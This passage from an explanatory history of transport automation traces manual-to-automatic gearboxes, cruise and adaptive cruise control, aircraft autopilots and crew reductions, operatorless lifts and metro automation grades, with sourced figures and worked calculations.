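Europe changed much later. In Germany, the UK, France, Italy and Spain, manuals fell from about 91 per cent of registrations in 2001 to 29 per cent in 2024, according to Automotive Addicts' *The Manual Transmission Is On Life Support In The USA*. The latest national figure is for Ireland, where three out of four cars sold in 2025 were automatic, up from 66 per cent in 2024, according to Byrne's *Automatic transmission dominant in 2025* (2025).

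The range of models on offer in the UK has also shifted toward automatics. Auto Repair Focus' *Manual gearbox in decline as more carmakers switch to automatic* reports that 225 of the 292 models on offer in 2026 came only with an automatic, up from 197 a year earlier. The count doesn't measure how many of each model people bought.

Fuel is probably a large part of the difference between the continents. For decades automatics cost more to buy and used more petrol than manuals, which mattered more to Europeans, who had smaller engines and paid higher fuel taxes. EPA explains that automatics gained gears faster than manuals, passed them in average number of gears in 2012, and are now generally more efficient. Byrne also cites fuel efficiency to explain the change in Ireland, where dual-clutch automatics, which work internally much like manuals, have generally used less fuel. He adds emissions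 rules and the growth of hybrid and electric cars as further reasons. Once automatics no longer used more fuel, the big European markets switched to them faster than America had. The manual share in those markets fell by 62 percentage points in 23 years, compared with about 34 points in 44 years in the United States.

### Cars with no gears to choose

Some of the recent growth in "automatics" comes from battery-electric cars, most of which have a single fixed ratio. One ratio is usually enough because an electric motor gives its full turning force from a standstill and works over a wide range of speeds, though a few fast cars, such as the Porsche Taycan, have two. Unlike an automatic petrol car, a single-speed electric car does not automate the choice of gear, because there is no choice to make.

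Sales statistics usually don't show this. EPA's transmission table, for example, counts electric cars as automatics. In its preliminary figures for 2025, 0.6 per cent of new vehicles had a manual gearbox and 9.8 per cent were battery-electric. In the remaining vehicles, about 90 per cent of the total, a machine usually set the ratio. In the European Union, battery-electric cars made up 17.4 per cent of registrations in 2025, up from 13.6 per cent the year before, according to *New car registrations*, a release from the carmakers' association ACEA.

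The driver of an electric car still chooses between forward and reverse, and can often choose how strongly the motor slows the car when they release the accelerator. On a long descent, a strong setting helps limit the car's speed, as a low gear used to.

### Did drivers want the job?

Some drivers value changing gear themselves. They can see a bend or a hill coming and select the right gear before they reach it, while the Hydra-Matic could react only to speed and pedal position. They also enjoy doing it well. When Ferrari announced in 2010 that it would phase out conventional manuals, enthusiasts objected. The replacement still let the driver choose every gear, but it removed the clutch pedal and the lever. Motor1 found that 22 per cent of Acura Integra buyers in the United States chose a manual in 2025, up from 19.8 per cent in 2024.

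Integra buyers don't represent drivers in general, since a manual gearbox is one of the reasons to buy that car. The Hydra-Matic's early sales are better evidence, because its buyers paid extra for it when a manual gearbox came as standard. They gave up a skill that many of them had never properly learned. The automatic also allowed people who could not work a clutch and gear lever to drive. After the war, Oldsmobile sold disabled veterans cars with a Hydra-Matic and special controls.

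European buyers' motives are harder to infer. The 91 per cent who bought manuals in 2001 may have liked changing gear, or may only have wanted the lower price and fuel bills. Buyers switched rapidly once automatics improved, which suggests that cost explains much of the earlier preference for manuals. But fewer manuals were also on sale by then, so some of those who switched had little choice.

Carmakers have begun to imitate gear changes for drivers who miss shifting. Hyundai's Ioniq 5 N, an electric car with a single fixed gear ratio, has shift paddles and a mode that simulates an eight-speed gearbox by varying the motor's output and playing engine sounds.

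## What did cruise control take over, and what did it leave?

A driver with a Hydra-Matic no longer chose the gears but still had to hold the car at a steady speed. On a long trip, that meant pressing the accelerator harder each time the car slowed on a hill and easing off each time it ran down the other side. Cruise control took over those corrections. It also gave drivers a control marked in miles per hour, which neither the Model T nor the first Hydra-Matics had.

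### Governors, clamps and an early patent

Some early speed devices were meant to restrain the driver. Scientific American's *Automatic Speed Governor* describes a switch that a passenger in the back of a chauffeur-driven car could set to a maximum speed. The chauffeur worked the throttle, but the device cut the ignition or shut off the engine's fuel if the car went faster than that.

Other devices only let the driver rest a foot. *Automatic Accelerator Control Kit, circa 1950*, from the museum The Henry Ford, describes an accessory that clamped the accelerator pedal in place with a ratchet and released it when the driver braked. Like the Model T's hand throttle, it held the throttle in a fixed position and did not respond to the car's speed. *Approaches and Trends in Automatic Speed Controls* (Ball, 1967) distinguishes such "throttle holders" from true speed controls, which move the throttle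 to keep a preset speed as the wind, slope and load change.

Clarence Walton Musser of Lancaster, Pennsylvania, had designed a true speed control by December 1938, when he applied for a patent. In the device that Musser (1941) described in *Speed Maintaining Control*, the speedometer cable turned a small generator, so the current rose with the car's speed. The current worked a set of valves that used suction from the engine to move a piston connected to the throttle. If the driver had selected 40 mph, the device engaged by itself when the car reached 40, and the driver could take their foot off the accelerator. Touching the brake disengaged the device. The driver could still go faster by pressing the accelerator, because the piston pulled on the throttle through a chain, which left the pedal free to open the throttle further.

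Ralph Teetor usually gets the credit for inventing cruise control, but he applied for his patent almost ten years after Musser, and his first device did less than Musser's.

### A pedal that pushed back

Teetor was an engineer who became president of Perfect Circle, a piston ring maker in Hagerstown, Indiana. He had been blind since childhood, so other people drove him. Hagerty's *Ralph Teetor* repeats the family's story that his patent lawyer could not keep a constant speed on trips to Detroit, and that the car's rocking led Teetor to look for a remedy. Smithsonian magazine's *The Sightless Visionary Who Invented Cruise Control* describes other influences as more likely, including the national 35 mph speed limit during the Second World War and Teetor's interest in road safety.

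*Speed control device for resisting operation of the accelerator* (Teetor, 1950), a patent filed in August 1948 and granted in August 1950, covers a pedal that becomes harder to press at a chosen speed. Teetor objected to governors that imposed a fixed maximum, because a driver sometimes has to speed up to avoid an accident. He also complained that drivers could not easily switch many existing devices between the higher setting suited to country roads and the lower one needed in town.

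In Teetor's design, the driver set a pointer on the dashboard to a speed. When the car reached that speed, a spinning governor opened a valve that let engine suction pull on a piston, and a rod attached to the piston pushed back against the accelerator pedal. The driver could press through the resistance to overtake, and the resistance then eased because a wider throttle opening weakens the suction.

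Teetor meant the driver to rest a foot against the resistance. If the car slowed on a gentle climb, the governor's weights moved inward and the pedal could travel a little further before the resistance began. On a descent, the resistance began sooner. A driver who kept a foot against it could therefore hold nearly the same speed uphill and downhill. The device measured the speed and determined how far the throttle should open, but the driver's leg still moved the pedal.

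The first good working model, in 1949, could not hold a speed without the driver's foot. Teetor's grandson told Smithsonian magazine that Teetor worried people would fall asleep at the wheel. Teetor eventually added that function anyway. In June 1954, Perfect Circle applied for a patent on a successor to his device that would both maintain a speed and discourage the driver from exceeding one.

Chrysler offered the finished product as an option on its 1958 cars under the name Auto-Pilot. Cadillac followed a year later and called it Cruise Control. Jalopnik's *Chrysler Debuted 'Auto-Pilot' Technology Way Back In 1958* compares Auto-Pilot with Tesla's Autopilot, which can also steer.

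### How the Auto-Pilot held a speed

The Auto-Pilot cost about $86. Rowsome (1958), in *What It's Like to Drive an Auto-Pilot Car*, explained to readers of the magazine *Popular Science* how it worked:

1. The driver turned a knob on the instrument panel, marked from 30 to 80 mph. The knob changed the force of a spring in a governor with spinning weights, much like Watt's. A flexible shaft turned the governor faster as the car went faster.
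2. The driver brought the car up to the chosen speed and pressed a button. An electromagnet pulled down a latch that joined two arms, one moved by an electric motor and the other linked to the throttle.
3. The governor moved a lever with electrical contacts on it. When the car slowed, a contact touched one of the arms and started the motor in the direction that opened the throttle. When the car went too fast, the lever touched the other arm and the motor ran in reverse.
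4. Once the car was steady at its set speed, the contacts sat clear of both arms and the motor stopped.
5. When the driver touched the brake pedal, the latch let go and the throttle returned to the driver's foot.

Turning the knob set the speed by changing the spring's force, which balanced the force of the spinning weights. As in the Hydra-Matic's governor, the weights' force grew with the square of the speed, so balancing them in the same position at 80 mph took about 1.8 times as much spring force as at 60.

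Drivers could also use the Auto-Pilot without pressing the button. In this mode, a spring resisted the pedal above the speed set on the dial, but the driver could push past it. Rowsome called this the "speed minder", and the automatic mode the "speed maintainer". The speed minder did the same job as Teetor's 1950 pedal, and the driver still worked the throttle. Carmakers have since revived the idea in some new cars, where the pedal pushes back when the driver exceeds the legal limit.

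In the maintainer mode, the driver's main safeguard was the brake pedal. In an early 1960s service text reproduced by the Imperial Club, Chrysler told mechanics to check the brake switch with a test lamp. The lamp had to go out within a quarter to half an inch of pedal movement, so a light press was enough for the driver to take back control of the throttle.

The release also offered some protection against faults. Rowsome warned that a sticking contact could, in theory, open the throttle. He thought the brake switch could still cut the latching circuit, though the driver would be frightened first.

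### Four thousand miles with the Auto-Pilot

Rowsome drove a car with an Auto-Pilot on a 4,000-mile run across the United States. On the New Jersey Turnpike, the Auto-Pilot, set to 60 mph, controlled the throttle for 76 miles in 76 minutes and 13 seconds, an average of 59.8 mph. He attributed the extra 13 seconds to having released it twice, once in traffic and once while deciding whether to overtake a police car.

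In the hills of West Virginia, the car's actual speed often drifted three or four miles an hour above or below the setting. Its average speed also stayed close to the setting there, because the fast and slow stretches cancelled out.

This was partly because the Auto-Pilot controlled only the throttle. If the car still gained speed on a steep descent with the throttle fully closed, the device had no other way to slow it. On a climb the engine had plenty of power, but the governor measured only the car's present speed, so it didn't open the throttle further until the hill had already slowed the car.

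A simple calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. On a 5 per cent grade, the road rises 5 metres for every 100 metres travelled, and gravity slows the car by about 5 per cent of *g*, or 0.49 metres per second every second. Suppose the throttle opens evenly over six seconds until the engine exactly makes up for the slope. The shortfall shrinks steadily from 0.49 to zero, so its average is half of 0.49, and

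*speed lost = ½ × 0.49 × 6 ≈ 1.5 m/s*,

or about 3.3 mph. The engine then has to give some extra power to bring the car back to its set speed. Six seconds is an assumption, and a throttle that responded in three would halve the loss. But some loss is unavoidable when the correction starts only after the speed has changed.

A driver can see the hill and act sooner than cruise control. Suppose a driver doing 60 mph opens the throttle at the same rate as cruise control would, but starts three seconds before the climb, about 80 metres from the foot of the hill. The car gains 0.8 mph before the slope begins, then loses it during the first three seconds of the climb. By then the engine is making up for the whole slope, so the car carries on at 60 mph. Engineers call this feedforward control, which means correcting for a disturbance before it affects the result.

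Rowsome didn't notice that he adjusted the accelerator ahead of hills until the Auto-Pilot took it over. He wrote that an experienced driver speeds up a little as a hill approaches and is ready to press harder once the engine is under load. According to the Imperial Club's owners' page, *"Auto-Pilot" Repair Information for Your Imperial*, looking ahead can also save fuel. A driver who sees a long descent coming can let the car slow by 5 or 10 mph near the top of a climb, while cruise control burns fuel to hold the set speed.

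### Holding a speed and choosing one

The speedometer showed that the Auto-Pilot hardly changed speed at the top of a steep rise, but to Rowsome it seemed to speed up. He worked out that a constant speed felt wrong there because he was used to easing off near a crest, where the driver can see less of the road ahead.

The same thing happened on open roads. With little traffic on a main highway in Texas or Louisiana, Rowsome would settle at about 65 mph, but his speed actually varied by four or five miles an hour as he adjusted for the road surface, side winds, slopes and whatever he could see half a mile ahead. If he set the Auto-Pilot to 65, the car went slightly too fast for some stretches. After a while he felt uneasy and turned the knob back a little, so he consistently drove slightly slower with the device than without it.

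Before cruise control, drivers used the same foot to choose a speed and to hold it, and the two jobs were hard to tell apart. The Auto-Pilot held a speed well on a good road. The driver still made the tactical decision of how fast to go, but made it less often, because having to reach for a knob made small changes less convenient.

Where the right speed changed a lot, the Auto-Pilot was more trouble than help. On secondary roads in Georgia and Alabama, 60-mph straights led into bends that had to be taken at 30 or even 25, and Rowsome had to keep releasing the latch. He didn't want it on narrow roads at night either, because he liked to adjust his speed as headlights came towards him. He also preferred to control the speed himself when overtaking. In 4,000 miles, he overtook only three times under automatic control, each time with miles of clear view.

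Rowsome finished 600-mile days fresher than he would have with an ordinary accelerator, and he did not think the Auto-Pilot lulled drivers. Even after thousands of miles, he wrote, he felt slightly wary when the engine sped up without his foot on the pedal. He thought this was because the driver had lent the machine a duty he or she was trained to perform.

This was one writer's experience in one car, and he did not measure his fatigue or alertness. His explanation also depends on having learned to drive without the device, so it may not hold for people who grew up with it. Some Auto-Pilots did not work as well as his. The Imperial Club's *1957, 1958, and 1959 Imperial & Chrysler Service Bulletins* lists a Chrysler bulletin of 24 December 1958 on correcting units that were "not Holding Regulated Speed". The bulletin applied to all 1958 Chryslers and Imperials with the option.

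Buyers adopted cruise control much more slowly than they had adopted the Hydra-Matic. Ball cites a trade headline from August 1963 that put that year's installations at 65,237, at a time when American factories were building around seven million cars a year. Smithsonian magazine dates wider acceptance to the oil embargo of 1973, when saving fuel became urgent.

### Adding the car in front

Ordinary cruise control works only while the road ahead is clear. A driver who catches up with a slower car has to brake, which releases the system, or change lanes. Adaptive cruise control handles the slower car by also measuring the distance to it.

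Most systems make this measurement with radar. A sensor at the front of the car sends out radio waves and picks up the echo from the vehicle ahead. The delay gives the distance. An echo from a car 150 metres away takes one millionth of a second to return. If the gap is closing, the echo returns at a slightly higher frequency, and the size of the shift gives the closing speed. At 77 gigahertz, a common frequency for car radar, closing at 10 metres per second raises the frequency by about 5 kilohertz.

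The driver usually sets the gap in seconds, not metres. The time gap is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed of the driver's own car. A two-second gap is 60 metres at 30 m/s (67 mph) and 30 metres at half that speed, so the car follows at a greater distance at higher speeds.

The system now has two targets, which can conflict. A claim in *Method and apparatus for automatic control of driving speed*, a patent, states a simple way to settle the conflict. The controller works out the speed that would keep the right interval, compares it with the speed the driver has set, and obeys the lower of the two:

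*commanded speed = the lower of (set speed, following speed)*.

The following speed can come from a rule such as

*following speed = speed of the car ahead + k × (actual distance − desired distance)*,

where *k* determines how strongly the controller reacts to an error in the gap. If the gap is too long, the rule gives a speed faster than the car ahead. If the gap is too short, it gives a slower one.

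Suppose a driver has set 30 m/s and a gap of two seconds, and comes up behind a lorry doing 25 m/s (56 mph). With *k* at 0.2 per second, and a car that reaches each commanded speed at once, the approach goes like this:

| Distance to the lorry | Car's speed | Target in force |
|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 30.0 m/s (67 mph) | Set speed |
| 85 m | 30.0 m/s (67 mph) | Both targets agree |
| 70 m | 27.9 m/s (62 mph) | Following speed |
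| 60 m | 26.4 m/s (59 mph) | Following speed |
| 50 m | 25.0 m/s (56 mph) | Following speed |

At 50 metres the car is two seconds behind the lorry and matches its speed. If the lorry leaves the lane, the following speed no longer applies and the car accelerates back to 30 m/s. Real controllers also limit how sharply the car speeds up and slows down, and must identify which of several echoes comes from the vehicle in the car's own lane.

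### The first adaptive systems

Mitsubishi reached adaptive cruise control in two steps, much as Teetor had moved from a warning pedal to automatic control. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that in 1991 the company fitted its Debonair saloon with a laser sensor that warned drivers about the distance ahead but did not control the car's speed. The 1995 Diamante used a similar sensor to control speed.

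Mitsubishi Motors (1998) dates this system, called Preview Distance Control, to January 1995 and claims it was a world first. The system adjusted the engine's output and the automatic transmission to keep a safe distance, but it did not apply the brakes. If the gap closed suddenly, it gave voice and visual warnings for the driver to slow down.

Radar and automatic braking followed within a few years. Nissan (1998) announced a system with a radar in the nose and control of both throttle and brakes, for a Japanese production car due in the summer of 1999. Mercedes offered its Distronic system on the S-Class in 1999. Continental (2019), which helped develop Distronic, calls it the first adaptive cruise control with long-range radar and gives the radar's range as 150 metres. Mitsubishi's laser system had already been on sale for about four years, although WardsAuto called Distronic the world's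 first "smart" cruise control at the time.

### From any gap to a short menu

How closely to follow another vehicle is a tactical decision that drivers made continuously before these systems. They could choose any gap, including a dangerous one. A driver might leave more room in the rain or behind a motorcycle, and less just before pulling out to overtake.

On Nissan's system, the driver chose a speed and one of three following distances. If the three settings had been 1, 1.5 and 2 seconds, a car at 60 mph would have followed at about 27, 40 or 54 metres. Engineers had chosen the three settings, and had also determined when the car would begin to slow, when it would brake, and how quickly it would speed up again once the road cleared. Drivers could override all of this by pressing either pedal, and the system then released control.

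Adaptive cruise control left the decision to overtake with the driver but made the need for it less obvious. With ordinary cruise control, a driver who comes up behind a slow lorry has to brake or overtake. Adaptive cruise control slows the car to match the lorry, and a driver who set the speed to 67 mph may take some time to notice that the car is doing 56. Rowsome found that he stayed slightly wary when a machine worked the accelerator. Researchers have since studied whether drivers stay attentive when the machine also manages the gap to the vehicle ahead.

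Some newer systems also respond to the road beyond the next car. The encyclopaedia article *Adaptive cruise control* describes predictive versions that adjust speed before the road changes, using navigation maps and, in some cases, road signs read by the car. This gives them some of the foresight that the Auto-Pilot lacked on hills and bends. The machine can also change the target speed, which Chrysler's drivers always set themselves with the knob.

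## Did aircraft, lifts and trains follow the same path?

When Chrysler put its speed-holding device on sale in 1958, aircraft had been able to hold themselves level for more than forty years, and some lifts had worked without an attendant for even longer. Trains followed in 1968, with the first automatically driven metro line. In each case a machine took over the continuous corrections, much as it did in the car, but the effect on jobs was very different. Airliners still carry two pilots and most metro trains still have a driver, while lift attendants have almost disappeared.

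### Holding an aircraft level

The pilot of an early aeroplane had to balance it constantly. When a gust dropped one wing, the pilot had to notice the tilt and raise the wing again. Elmer Sperry, an American engineer who made gyroscopic compasses for ships, and his son Lawrence designed a stabiliser to do this. Lawrence demonstrated it near Paris in June 1914. He flew past the judges with his hands in the air while his mechanic climbed out along a wing, and the stabiliser moved the controls to offset the mechanic's weight.

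1. Small, heavy wheels spun in pivoted frames. A fast-spinning wheel resists any change in the direction of its axis, so the wheels kept their position while the aircraft tilted around them.
2. The tilt changed the angle between the wheels' frame and the aircraft, and this set a servomotor going.
3. The servomotor moved the control surfaces to push the low wing up.
4. As the aircraft came level, the angle closed and the controls returned to centre.

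This is the same feedback loop as in Watt's governor, except that it controls an angle instead of a speed. Later autopilots added a gyroscope for heading and a pressure gauge for altitude.

In 1931 the American pilot Wiley Post flew round the world in just under nine days with a navigator, Harold Gatty. Two years later he did it alone in under eight days with a Sperry autopilot, though he had to stop to have it repaired. Weber (2014), in *Where to?*, a history of self-guiding vehicles, suggests that the solo flight might have been impossible without the autopilot, because it let Post fly and navigate at the same time. The autopilot took over part of the flying, but Post still had to do all the navigation.

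### Landing and following a route

An autopilot can drift a few metres at 10,000 feet without doing harm, but it has to be more precise near a runway. Automatic landing relies on two radio beams sent from the airfield, one marking the centreline of the runway and the other a descent path of about three degrees. The autopilot measures how far the aircraft is from each beam and steers the aircraft back towards them.

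Just above the runway, the aircraft has to slow its descent. A radio altimeter measures the height of the wheels above the ground, and the autopilot reduces the rate of descent as that height shrinks. With illustrative numbers, the rule might be

*descent rate in m/s = (height in metres + 2.5) / 4.6*.

An airliner flying at 140 knots on a three-degree path descends at about 3.8 metres per second. The rule gives the same rate at a height of 15 metres, then 1.6 metres per second at 5 metres and about 0.5 at touchdown. Without the added 2.5, the descent rate would fall to zero along with the height, and the aircraft would float along the runway.

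A British European Airways Trident made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers in June 1965, on a flight from Paris to London. The airline had good reason to want automatic landing, because fog often closed London's airports at the time. Pilots still make most landings by hand and use the automatic system mainly in poor visibility.

The flight management computer, which became standard on new airliners such as the Boeing 767 in the early 1980s, took over more of the pilots' work. The pilots enter the route as a series of named points, or load it from the airline. The computer works out where the aircraft is, which way to turn at each point, and when to climb and descend, then sends targets to the autopilot. In terms of the three levels of driving, the autopilot does the operational work and the computer does much of the tactical work.

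The flight management system also works out an economical speed, using a "cost index" supplied by the airline. This is the cost of flying time divided by the cost of fuel. Suppose flying faster saves six minutes but burns an extra 300 kg of fuel at 80 cents a kilogram, or $240. If a minute costs the airline $30, the time saved is worth $180 and the slower speed is cheaper. At $50 a minute, it is worth $300 and the faster speed is cheaper. The pilots enter the cost index, but it usually comes from an airline office.

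### From five in the cockpit to two

A long-distance airliner of the 1940s could have five people on its flight deck. Two were pilots, and the other three have gone:

| Job | Work | What made it unnecessary | When it went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio operator | Sending and receiving Morse code | Clear voice radio, which pilots could use themselves | 1940s and 1950s |
| Navigator | Fixing the aircraft's position from stars, radio signals and dead reckoning | Inertial navigation, which tracks position from the aircraft's own accelerations | 1960s and 1970s |
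| Flight engineer | Watching and adjusting engines, fuel, electrical power and cabin pressure | Automatic control and monitoring, with warnings on the pilots' screens | From the 1980s |

Automation explains the second and third of these better than the first. Voice radio removed the need for Morse without automating the rest of the radio operator's job, and the pilots took over the remaining work.

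Removing the flight engineer from the cockpit involved a labour dispute as well as a technical change. Pilots' unions in the United States argued for a crew of three, but in 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new jets. Boeing converted the 767s it had already begun building with an engineer's station. The two remaining pilots spend much of a flight monitoring automatic systems, and lapses in monitoring have contributed to accidents.

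The next step would be to fly with one pilot. Manufacturers have proposed two forms: extended minimum crew operations, in which one pilot can be alone at the controls during the cruise (Dubois, *EASA-Commissioned Report Renews Single-Pilot Operations Debate*), and single-pilot operations for the whole flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began studying both in 2021. In January 2025 it postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*).

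Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed the risks of flying with one pilot at the controls in *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*, written for EASA. The project could not show that one pilot would be as safe as two with current cockpit designs, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025). This does not show that one pilot would be less safe, but a regulator that requires equal safety has to treat both findings the same way.

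IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, lists difficulties with single-pilot flying that have little to do with moving the controls: workload, fatigue, the pilot falling ill, security, and threats that grow into errors because nobody else is there to catch them. Its members' jobs are at stake, but the list follows EASA's own assessment. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, the agency wants flight decks that can manage workload, track the pilot's health and detect security threats, with autonomous backups, before it reconsiders.

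Airbus has flown an A350 that taxied, took off and landed itself. FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now* describes the two pilots keeping their hands just above the controls. AFM's *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) expected Airbus to continue its research. But EASA's decision is not due until 2030, and in 2026 a large airliner still has a crew of two pilots, as the 767 did in 1982.

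### The lift attendant's skill

A lift attendant's job was much like a driver's. The Museum of American Heritage describes a surviving hand-operated Otis lift with a controller for speed and direction, a panel that showed when somebody had pressed a call button, and a floor control that the attendant had to press before the doors would open.

The attendant had to stop the car level with the floor, and this became harder as lifts got faster. For a steady deceleration,

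*stopping distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration)*.

A lift car that slows by 1 metre per second every second needs 2 metres to stop from 2 m/s and 8 metres to stop from 4 m/s. At 4 m/s, the attendant therefore had to start slowing more than two storeys before the right floor, and starting a tenth of a second late put the car 40 cm out. Attendants did make mistakes. *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* (Henn, 2015), a radio report, also describes hurried businessmen jumping the gap into cars that were already leaving, sometimes with terrible results.

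Automatic devices took over the lift attendant's work in stages. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series by the historian Lee Gray, quotes a patent filed by Otis engineers in 1925 that describes the order. At first the attendant controlled starting, stopping, direction and how quickly the car sped up and slowed down. Then automatic devices set those rates. Next came automatic levelling, which brought the car exactly to the floor, and after that a device that set the point where the car began to slow.

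In another of the 1925 designs, the attendant only pressed buttons for the floors that passengers asked for, worked the doors and started the car. The car did the rest, including stopping for people waiting on other floors. The panel in the car still showed the attendant where people were waiting, though Gray remarks that this seems redundant, since the car stopped for them anyway.

### Buttons before trust

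Small lifts took a shorter route. An earlier instalment of Gray's series, Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* for 1886 to 1895, starts with a lift that John Clark of Boston designed in 1886. It had an up button and a down button, and the passenger had to hold one down for the whole ride and let go at the right floor. In 1891 Andrew Coyle gave the car one button per floor, which the passenger had to press only once. Cyprien Mailloux, another inventor of the 1890s, wanted a lift for "unskilled persons" in private houses.

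These buildings often had no attendant whose work could be automated in stages. Coyle's lift could serve only one passenger or group at a time, because a switch under the floor blocked calls from outside while anyone was in the car. That suited a house but would not have worked in an office tower during the morning rush. Large buildings needed collective control, in which the lift stores every call and answers them in floor order, regardless of who pressed first.

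By May 1925, Otis also had a design for several lifts working together without an attendant. Yet Nichols (2018), in *The Evolution of Elevators*, dates the first operatorless lift to 1950, at the Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas, while Henn dates it to 1900. Both dates make sense if Henn means the small push-button lift and Nichols means the kind that could handle a busy office building. Nichols works for Otis and gives the company's milestones.

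Manual doors may explain part of the 25-year wait. In the attendant-free design of 1925, passengers had to open and close the car door themselves, and Nichols dates automatic doors to 1948. Cost is a less likely explanation, at least by the time Otis was selling complete systems for offices. According to Time's *Goods & Services*, Otis's electronically controlled lifts in an insurance building in Evanston, Illinois, cost only 2½ per cent more to install than lifts with attendants.

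Many passengers did not want to ride in a lift without an operator. Gray told Henn that people walked into the early automatic lifts, looked around and walked out to ask where the operator was. Half a century later, manufacturers were still trying to overcome this reluctance. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* describes the "Phantom Voice" that Westinghouse introduced in New York in 1954, a tape recording that asked passengers to press a button or let go of the doors. One of its messages began "Be calm". Otis brought out a rival a year later.

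The *New Yorker* reported at the time that owners were putting attendants into many of the new automatic lifts until tenants were brave enough to press the buttons themselves. These lifts could already run without attendants, who were there to reassure the passengers.

### The strike of 1945

On 24 September 1945, about 15,000 lift attendants, doormen, porters and other workers in New York's commercial buildings went on strike. In *Working-Class New York*, the historian Joshua Freeman writes that more than a million and a half people stayed at home or milled about in the streets, since few could or would climb dozens of flights of stairs. After five days the governor pressed both sides into arbitration, and the strikers got favourable terms.

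A popular account treats this strike as the turning point for automatic lifts. Henn says that building owners then demanded a change and that the industry set out to win over the public with advertisements showing children and grandmothers at the buttons. It is plausible that a week of empty offices made owners keener to do without attendants, but Henn's short report cites no orders or owners' records to show it. The report also gets at least one fact wrong, describing the strike's $100 million cost as lost taxes. Freeman gives that figure as the loss to the economy and puts the fall in federal tax collections at $8 million a day.

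The timing also fits other causes. Automatic doors and control systems for busy buildings arrived between 1948 and the early 1950s, so owners who wanted to replace their attendants in 1945 had little to buy. The number of attendants fell only afterwards. According to a 1963 news report on Realtime1960s, the union president Thomas Shortman said that New York had 35,000 attendants in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963. If he was right, more than 70 per cent of the jobs disappeared in thirteen years. Even then, according to the same report, some women would not board an empty lift and waited until half a dozen people were inside.

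The economist James Bessen found that automation had completely eliminated only one of the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, that of lift operator, as Quartz's *Automation has totally eliminated just one US occupation* reports. Part of the operator's work passed to the passengers, who now press the buttons, just as the pilots now talk on the radio.

### Naming a floor and getting a car

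With ordinary buttons, the passenger presses "up" in the lobby, boards whichever car comes and then selects a floor. With destination dispatch, the passenger enters the floor in the lobby, and a screen shows which car to take.

Leo Port proposed this in Australia in 1961. According to *ETD Algorithm with Destination Dispatch and Booster Options*, a technical paper on a later system, he had found that up and down buttons confused people, and he wanted to put passengers for the same floor in the same car. Barney, in *The History of Lift Traffic Control*, explains that Port had only relays, so his system could not adapt its assignments to the traffic. G. D. Closs described an adaptive version in 1970, and a major lift company partly implemented it in 1990, when computers had become powerful enough.

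The computer tries the new passenger in each car and works out how much the total journey time of everyone involved would grow, counting both waiting and riding. It picks the car with the smallest increase:

*cost of a car = new passenger's journey time + delay to that car's other passengers*.

Suppose a passenger wants to go to the twelfth floor. Car B would get her there in 40 seconds, but the extra stop would delay four other people by 10 seconds each, for a total of 80 seconds. Car A would take 55 seconds but is stopping at twelve anyway, so the total is only 55 and she gets car A. She arrives 15 seconds later than she would have in car B, but the group saves 25 seconds overall.

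On its own, the method could keep an unlucky passenger waiting for a long time, so Closs added a penalty for any wait above a set maximum. One version in Barney's paper adds 300 to the cost plus 10 for every second over the limit. If a car would keep someone waiting five seconds too long, the penalty is 350, and that car almost never gets the call. Grouping helps most in the morning, when a crowd leaves the lobby for many different floors, and doesn't help in the evening rush, when nearly everyone is going to the ground floor.

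Barney dislikes the term "destination control" because the choice of destination "belongs solely to the passenger". The algorithm does leave that choice to the passenger, but the building can restrict it. *Destination Dispatch Elevators*, instructions from the University of California, San Francisco, for one of its towers, tells visitors to enter a floor and swipe a card at a kiosk, which assigns a car only if the card allows that floor. The cars have no floor buttons inside, so anyone who boards the wrong one has to get out and start again at a kiosk.

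### Trains and their four grades

Rails already steer a train, so the driver of a metro train mainly has to start, hold the right speed, stop at the right place and look after the doors. The railway industry grades automation by how much of this the staff still do:

- **Grade 1:** A driver drives. Automatic equipment brakes the train if it passes a stop signal or goes too fast.
- **Grade 2:** The system drives from one station to the next and stops the train. A driver in the cab starts it, usually works the doors, and deals with problems.
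- **Grade 3:** Nobody sits in the cab. An attendant on board looks after the doors and emergencies.
- **Grade 4:** The train can run with no staff on board.

London's Victoria line, which opened in 1968, was the first full metro line to work at what is now called grade 2. The operator closed the doors and pressed two buttons together. Coded electrical signals in the rails then told the equipment on the train how fast it could go, and if the signals stopped, so did the train. On the approach to a station, further signals at fixed points gave the speed the train should have reached by then. This is the lift attendant's stopping problem, solved for speed:

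*speed = √(2 × deceleration × distance left)*.

A train braking at 1 metre per second every second should be travelling at about 14 m/s (32 mph) with 100 metres to go, and at half that speed with 25 metres to go. The equipment compared the train's actual speed with this target and adjusted the brakes.

Older London lines had a driver at the front and a guard who worked the doors. The Victoria line combined the two jobs from its first day, so automating the driving eliminated the guard's job and left one person in the cab, as there still is nearly six decades later.

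Elsewhere, Grade 4 started on new lines. *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), dates the first Grade 4 line to 1981. By the end of 2023, 60 cities had at least one such line, compared with 13 in 2000. These lines totalled 2,279 km, or 11 per cent of the world's metro length, and two-thirds of the driverless length was in Asia and the Pacific. Riyadh has since opened six driverless lines totalling 176 km, the longest such system in the world according to Gulf News' *World's top 15 longest driverless Metros* (2025).

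Automated metros have grown quickly, but their growth has been hard to predict. An old forecast, reported in International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025*, was met two years early. UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) counted 1,026 km at the end of 2018 and projected that the total would triple by 2023 if projects kept to plan, but it only a little more than doubled. The totals also depend on what counts as a metro. Rollingstock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030* cites a study, partly by UITP, that found only 1,686 km in 2023.

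Converting an old line is harder than building a new driverless one, since engineers may have to fit new signals, trains and platform doors while the line is still carrying passengers. Some cities are trying it, and Community of Metros' *Metro Automation* cites Madrid's Line 6 as an example.

### An easy environment and a safe place to stop

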